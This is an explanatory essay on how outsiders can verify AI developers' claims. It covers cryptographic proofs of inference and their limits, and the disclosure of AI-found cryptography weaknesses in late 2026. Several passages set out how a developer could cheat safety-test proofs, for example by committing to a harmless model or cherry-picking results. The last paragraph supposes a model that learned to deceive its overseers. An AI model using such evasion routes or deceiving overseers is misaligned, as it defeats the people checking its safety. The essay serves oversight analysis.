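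*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that FlashProve multiplies the cost of computing by 70 to 95. Few companies would pay that for every customer's question, but a developer may need to prove the results of a safety test only once. An hour of computing would become three or four days, which a large company could easily afford.

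The length of the test is a more serious obstacle. *Sable* (2026), which describes a rival system, reports that FlashProve works with a context of 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words of English. That is enough for many short questions, but evaluators often test for sabotage or hacking by giving a model long tasks, whose transcripts can be many times longer.

FlashProve also proves the result of a slightly different calculation from the one that produced the response, because it uses a version of the model with whole-number arithmetic. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, points out that this version can diverge from the model customers use, especially over long texts. Song's alternative checks random samples of the original calculation, but in its default setting a company could skip almost half of the work and still pass. Song chose this setting to catch crude cheating, such as switching every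 response to a cheaper model. Lowering the amount a company could skip to 10% requires about 6.6 times as much computation for the proof.

Even a perfect proof about committed weights gives outsiders little information about what those weights are. Gong, Liu and Li (2026) showed in *Hollow-LLM Attack* that a company could commit to a model that appears large but does only the work of a much smaller one, and still produce valid proofs. A dishonest developer could similarly commit to a harmless model, prove that it passed every safety test, and use a different one for its own research. Customers could detect a switch if every response came with a proof, but outsiders don't receive responses from a model that the company uses only internally.

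A developer could also run 50 tests and prove only the results it liked. Google avoided this problem by generating its inputs from the circuit, and a developer could similarly use a hash of the weights to select questions from a large public list. But the developer could then make tiny changes to the weights until the hash selected easy questions. Google's 9,024 tests made this kind of cheating hopeless, but it would be easier on a safety test, which might have only 100 questions. It would be safer to select the questions using a random number that an outsider publishes after the developer has committed to the weights.

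### Arguments that depend on judgement

Google could prove its claim because adding two points on an elliptic curve has an agreed definition, and a program can check the answer. Nobody has an equivalent program for checking whether a model has dangerous goals, or whether a test resembles the situations in which the model might cause harm. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a secret input passed a stated check, but people still have to decide whether that check was appropriate.

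A developer could try to avoid this by writing its safety argument as a formal deduction. It would list its premises, such as DeepMind's premise that "a model must be highly stealthy to cause severe harm", and prove that a low level of risk follows from them. The proof might be flawless, but critics mostly dispute the premises. Barrett and colleagues could use the CrowdStrike failure to dispute DeepMind's premise because they had read it. If the developer also kept its premises secret, the proof would be worthless, because any conclusion can be proved from some set of premises, even if only by assuming the conclusion.

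Such a proof might cover little in practice, as Anthropic's survey of 16 employees about Claude Opus 4.6 shows. Anthropic could have committed to the recorded answers and proved that it had counted them correctly. But the proof would not have exposed the missing answer or the overly broad lowest option on the questionnaire. METR found both by reading the questions and asking how Anthropic had obtained the answers.

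## AI-found weaknesses in cryptography in late 2026

Google withheld its circuits because they might one day help someone with a large quantum computer. By late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI faced a similar choice about attacks that their unreleased AI models had found. Anthropic published its results on lattice cryptography, which cryptographers designed to resist quantum computers, and outside experts published an assessment the same day. Within a week the public learned that both companies had also found weaknesses in cryptography that people already use. The companies had reported those weaknesses to the US government but have not said which algorithms are affected.

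### Advance notice of the HAWK attack

Anthropic had handled a smaller case that summer. HAWK, a method for signing digital documents, was a candidate for a US standard meant to resist quantum computers. Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, took about 60 hours to find a better attack on it. For a small version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected number of steps needed to recover a key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸. Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June and published the attack in July, when it also notified the public mailing list of NIST, the US standards agency. Nobody was using HAWK yet, so the early notice put no one at risk.

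Outsiders could judge the result as soon as it appeared. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, assessed it the next day in *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* (Green, 2026). He noted that the attack ran in a few hours against a weakened version of HAWK that its designers had provided as a challenge. He also thought the attack extended well-known tools and did not need fundamentally new mathematics.

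An attack takes much longer to check when nobody can run it. Mythos Preview spent a week improving an attack on a simplified form of AES, a widely used cipher. Two Anthropic researchers, who were not experts in cryptography, then needed nearly a month to become confident that the method was correct. In the same post, Anthropic asked what researchers should do if a model found a weakness with immediate real-world consequences, and said academia, government and industry would all have to help answer.

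### The lattice results and their reviewers

NIST's main replacements for RSA and elliptic curves are ML-KEM, for agreeing on secret keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures. Their security depends on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Both standards use structured lattices, whose repeating algebraic pattern makes them more efficient than unstructured lattices but may also make them easier to attack.

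Anthropic shared drafts with independent cryptographers and the US government on 16 November, and published four papers with computer-checked proofs on 30 November. One described a quantum algorithm for attacking certain structured lattices, and the other three strengthened the case for unstructured ones.

The cryptographers belonged to the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), which became public only the day before the papers did. CIRG lists 21 members from universities and companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, including Green and Dan Boneh, a co-author of Google's paper on quantum attacks. They serve in a personal capacity and advise on how to disclose a break and whom to tell. Steve Weis, who works at Anthropic, announced the group but said it was independent of the company. Otto (2026) pointed out in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption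 discoveries* that the group's website did not explain how it would choose incidents or publish findings, or whether it had any formal authority. Anthropic sent the results to "several" members, and the public doesn't know how it chose them.

Because a computer had checked the proofs, the reviewers could concentrate on how much computation the attack would need against the real standards. They used AI models to help improve the attack and estimate that amount. Their report, CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), concludes that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would be far too few to break the smallest versions. Earlier attacks need much less computation, and even those are far from feasible.

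The attack matters because making a structured lattice larger can add much less security against it than against an attack that takes exponential time. Each component of the lattice has a size n, and with a fixed number of components the new attack takes about n^(c·log₂ n) steps for some constant c. Doubling n from 256 to 512 raises that from 2^(64c) to 2^(81c), while an attack that takes 2ⁿ steps would go from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹². But if c were 16, a figure invented for this example, the new attack would need 2¹⁰²⁴ steps even at n = 256, which is impossible in practice. ML-KEM and ML-DSA also keep n at 256 and gain security by adding components, so the attack's advantage at larger n doesn't apply to them.

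CIRG expected the attack to improve. It told users to choose the highest security level they could support and to combine methods based on different mathematics. It also asked standards bodies to prepare more alternatives. It still advised everyone to keep moving to post-quantum cryptography, because a quantum computer could break today's systems with far fewer resources than the new attack needs.

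This assessment followed days of rumours. According to The Information's *Why Anthropic’s Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts*, employees had posted vague hints on social media and some researchers said they had seen the findings. Some of the early rumours may have come from a misreading of the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, according to *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Zvi, 2026). Aaronson had written that the labs were almost certainly sitting on "one or more bombshells". CIRG's launch added to the speculation because its website listed a forthcoming statement without naming its subject.

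Once the papers were published, journalists could quote an outside estimate of the danger. On the day of publication, Otto (2026) told readers in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that they had no reason to worry. Sceptics could also test CIRG's estimate against the published algorithm, so they did not have to trust a panel that an Anthropic employee had announced.

They could not test Anthropic's report that it had found no better non-quantum attacks on mainstream lattice systems. How reassuring that finding is depends on how hard the company looked. CIRG asked AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems they could not break, and how much effort they spent on each.

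### Five days of statements

On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects US government secrets and breaks foreign codes, told operators of the government's most sensitive systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. It said AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect some cryptographic systems in use. In a joint statement the same day, the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the White House's cyber office said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat", according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026).

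Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle endorsed the government's guidance that day. Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026) is two sentences long and mentions no discovery.

On 3 December Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists that the discovery was "new" and "valid", affected other algorithms in current use, and was separate from the lattice work. He would not name the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). Whitehouse saw no immediate threat and did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery. That evening NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards and urged organisations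 to adopt them faster.

The *Financial Times* had meanwhile linked the warning to Anthropic and OpenAI, and the two companies confirmed the link in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026). They said their researchers had separately found the weaknesses "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and are unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies said they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They did not name any algorithm and said they were not publishing their methods or exact discovery timelines.

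On 6 December, Constantin (2026) reported on the statement in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*. By then, neither company nor any of the agencies had officially identified an affected algorithm.

### Mixed messages and guesswork

One of the statements of 2 December called for immediate action and another said there was no immediate and widespread threat, but both could be true. Steven Bellovin, in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), explained that the NSA wants to keep some secrets for 75 years or more. An adversary can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them decades later, so a slow or expensive attack already matters to the NSA even if it doesn't threaten someone's shopping history. The NSA's announcement warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later.

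Readers also confused the two sets of findings. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, linked the NSA's warning to the lattice papers, which had appeared two days earlier. NIST's statement did little to clear up the confusion. In it, NIST said it had assessed the research Anthropic had reported, which probably means the lattice papers, and did not mention the private discoveries.

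Experts had to infer from hints which algorithms were affected. In detailed guidance, the NSA told operators to look for several kinds of algorithm, including most elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521, but accepted RSA with 3,072-bit keys as a stopgap. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, studied this guidance in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026). He inferred that 256-bit elliptic curves, which secure much of the web, were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". He also inferred that the attack runs on ordinary computers, because a quantum attack would be urgent only after a big advance in quantum hardware, and nobody had mentioned one.

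The list of algorithms is weaker evidence of a new discovery than it looks. Matishak and Martin noted that none of the listed methods had approval for national security systems, so the NSA might have written much the same list without any new discovery. Valsorda pointed to a better clue, the NSA's hurry. The agency had previously advised against hybrids, but it now allowed a widely available one that combines an elliptic curve with ML-KEM, so that an attacker has to break both.

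Other experts reached somewhat different conclusions. Most of the views in the table appear in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026), a critical account by a privacy and security researcher.

| Who | Basis | Elliptic curves | RSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matthew Prince, head of Cloudflare | Cloudflare had a briefing | Assume affected | Assume affected |
| Filippo Valsorda | NSA guidance | 256-bit curves likely broken or weakened | Might be fine for now |
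| Steven Bellovin | NSA guidance | Some no longer strong enough | Still acceptable |
| Bruce Schneier | An unnamed source | P-256 "broken" | No view given |

Even readers who correctly guessed the algorithm would learn little about how severe the weakness was. Schneier warned that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people. They may call an algorithm broken if any attack on it is faster than it should be, even if that attack is impractical to run. Prince first told people "do not ignore this" but, according to Shostack's *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* (2026), later retreated to advising them to follow the NSA's guidelines. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, said people were reading too much into the advisories.

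Investors also had to guess. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) reported in *The world is not ending* that Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged that week while cybersecurity shares soared. Bitcoin relies on a 256-bit elliptic curve, so selling was reasonable if Valsorda was right, but many people sold for no good reason if he was wrong or if the attack costs more than any thief could steal.

### The case for silence and the case against

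The companies' statement suggests why they were withholding their methods, though they did not give their reasons outright. They wrote that "American labs are not the only research labs" and that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. They have restricted access to the findings and are strengthening safeguards so that their models don't help anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. When journalists asked Whitehouse why the details were secret, he referred them to the NSA.

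A software maintainer can often fix a flaw in days, as OpenSSL did, but replacing a type of encryption across the internet takes years. The NCSC's deadline for the highest-priority systems is the end of 2030. Publishing a practical attack now would expose everyone who had not yet switched, and any old messages an adversary had stored. That is a strong reason to withhold the method but a weaker one to withhold the algorithm's name, because operators need the name to decide what to replace first, and attackers can study the NSA's guidance for clues to it, as Valsorda did.

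The weaknesses may not stay secret for long. If two companies found weaknesses within months of each other, a third could do the same, and it now knows from the official statements that there is something to find. Craig Gidney gave the same warning about Google's circuits, which stayed secret for 63 days. Neither company has named a date or condition for publishing, so outsiders can't tell whether the secrecy is temporary or permanent.

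Soghoian's main complaint was that the people who could explain the danger were silent. As he understood it, they had agreed to secrecy and risked losing access to the most important event of their careers if they spoke. Everyone else had to rely on fragments of information that might be wrong. He feared this would lead to a rushed upgrade, which would cost more than a planned one and could take important systems offline.

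He also asked whether the NSA had already known about the weaknesses. If it had kept them secret to exploit them, everyone else had lost years they could have spent preparing. He offered no evidence that it had, and said that only people with access to classified information could answer. He wanted people from outside the intelligence agencies to help decide whether to keep such weaknesses secret. The companies say they reported the weaknesses promptly, but the public can't fully check that either, because the companies won't say exactly when they found them.

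### What an outsider can reasonably believe

The two separate discoveries are good evidence that at least one weakness is real. Suppose, for illustration, that each company had a 10% chance of being mistaken and that their mistakes were independent. The chance that both were wrong would then be 1%. The two results support each other only if they concern the same weakness, and the companies have not said whether they do. If they concern different weaknesses, each result would still have a 10% chance of being wrong.

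The disclosure would have been an odd way for Anthropic and OpenAI to advertise their models. The NSA announced the discoveries without naming either company, and the two confirmed their role only after a newspaper had reported it. They did have a motive to advertise, since AI companies gain from seeming to have powerful models, and Anthropic had sold shares to the public for the first time on 19 November, according to ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026).

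The agencies' endorsement makes the discovery more credible because the NSA employs many mathematicians and has the skill to check an attack. It is less clear how much the British confirmation adds. Whitehouse called the discovery valid, but the NCSC had learned of it from its US partner through classified channels, and he did not say whether British experts had checked the mathematics themselves. If they relied on the NSA's analysis, their confirmation is not an independent check.

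People can follow much of the NSA's advice without trusting the agency. NIST developed the recommended standards in an open process, independent cryptographers had just assessed the latest attack on them, and a hybrid should protect users even if one of its two parts fails. This also makes it less plausible that the NSA is steering people towards encryption it can break, as someone who distrusts it might suspect.

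Anthropic and OpenAI say they will move their systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had expected. This suggests they take the weakness seriously, since few companies would accept that expense and disruption for one they thought trivial. But the move is only a promise so far, and they would have had to switch eventually. Outsiders will be able to check the companies' public servers, which reveal the encryption methods they support when someone connects, but not their internal systems.

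The NCSC, by contrast, has not changed its 2030 timetable. The companies may know more than the NCSC about how fast attacks will improve, or they may find it easier to move quickly than a whole country does. Outsiders have good reason to believe that the weaknesses exist, but almost no basis for judging what resources an attack would need or how soon one might become practical. CIRG did estimate this for the lattice results.

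### What a hash, a proof or a panel could have added

Each company could have published a hash of its findings, with a random string added to prevent guessing, before it learned about the other's work. Readers could then confirm, when the findings are published, that the companies made their discoveries separately and that neither had rewritten its account. The date of each hash would also have shown that the company had the text by then, which would help readers judge whether it told the government promptly. The main risk was that publishing a hash in the autumn would have revealed that there was a secret. That risk largely disappeared on 2 December. A hash published now would still let readers check later that the companies had not rewritten their findings since, but not whether the findings are correct or serious.

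A demonstration would be more convincing. If the attack can run on an ordinary computer, outsiders could create a new public key and challenge the company to find the private one. If the company succeeded, outsiders would learn that the attack works and which algorithm it breaks, but not how it works. A zero-knowledge proof could also hide the algorithm. The outsiders would supply public keys for several algorithms, and the company would prove that it had recovered at least one of the private keys without showing which.

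If the attack takes too much computation to run on full-size keys, the company would have to demonstrate it on shorter ones, as with the challenge version of HAWK, and outsiders would need a separate argument about how the computation grows with key length. The company could instead try to give a zero-knowledge proof of a theorem about the attack's speed, but current tools are slow even for simple theorems. Any successful demonstration might also cause more alarm than the official statements did and encourage other groups to look for the attack.

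A few members of a panel like CIRG could have read the findings and reported how severe they were without naming the algorithm. They could have said, for example, whether an attack on a full-size key would cost more than a billion dollars. The public does not know whether any members have seen the findings. If Soghoian is right that the experts who have seen them are sworn to secrecy, the companies and the government could provide much of the missing reassurance by letting those experts publish a short verdict.

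More readers would increase the risk of leaks. By Conjecture's arithmetic, if each person is 99% likely to keep the secret, the chance that all 21 CIRG members would keep it is about 81%, compared with 97% for three people. Officials might also refuse to show classified material to members who live and work outside the United States. Three or four readers with the right to publish their conclusions would be a sensible compromise. It would help if someone other than the companies or the NSA chose them.

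A similar warning about a dangerous AI model would be harder to act on. In the cryptography case, people already had new standards to move to, so they could protect themselves without knowing what was wrong with the old ones. If a company privately told officials that its unreleased model had learned to deceive the people overseeing it, the public would have no tested replacement to adopt, and a panel could not settle how serious the danger was by calculating the cost of an attack. It would have to examine the model and the company's evidence, and people deciding whether to use the company's other models would need to know much more about what the panel had found.
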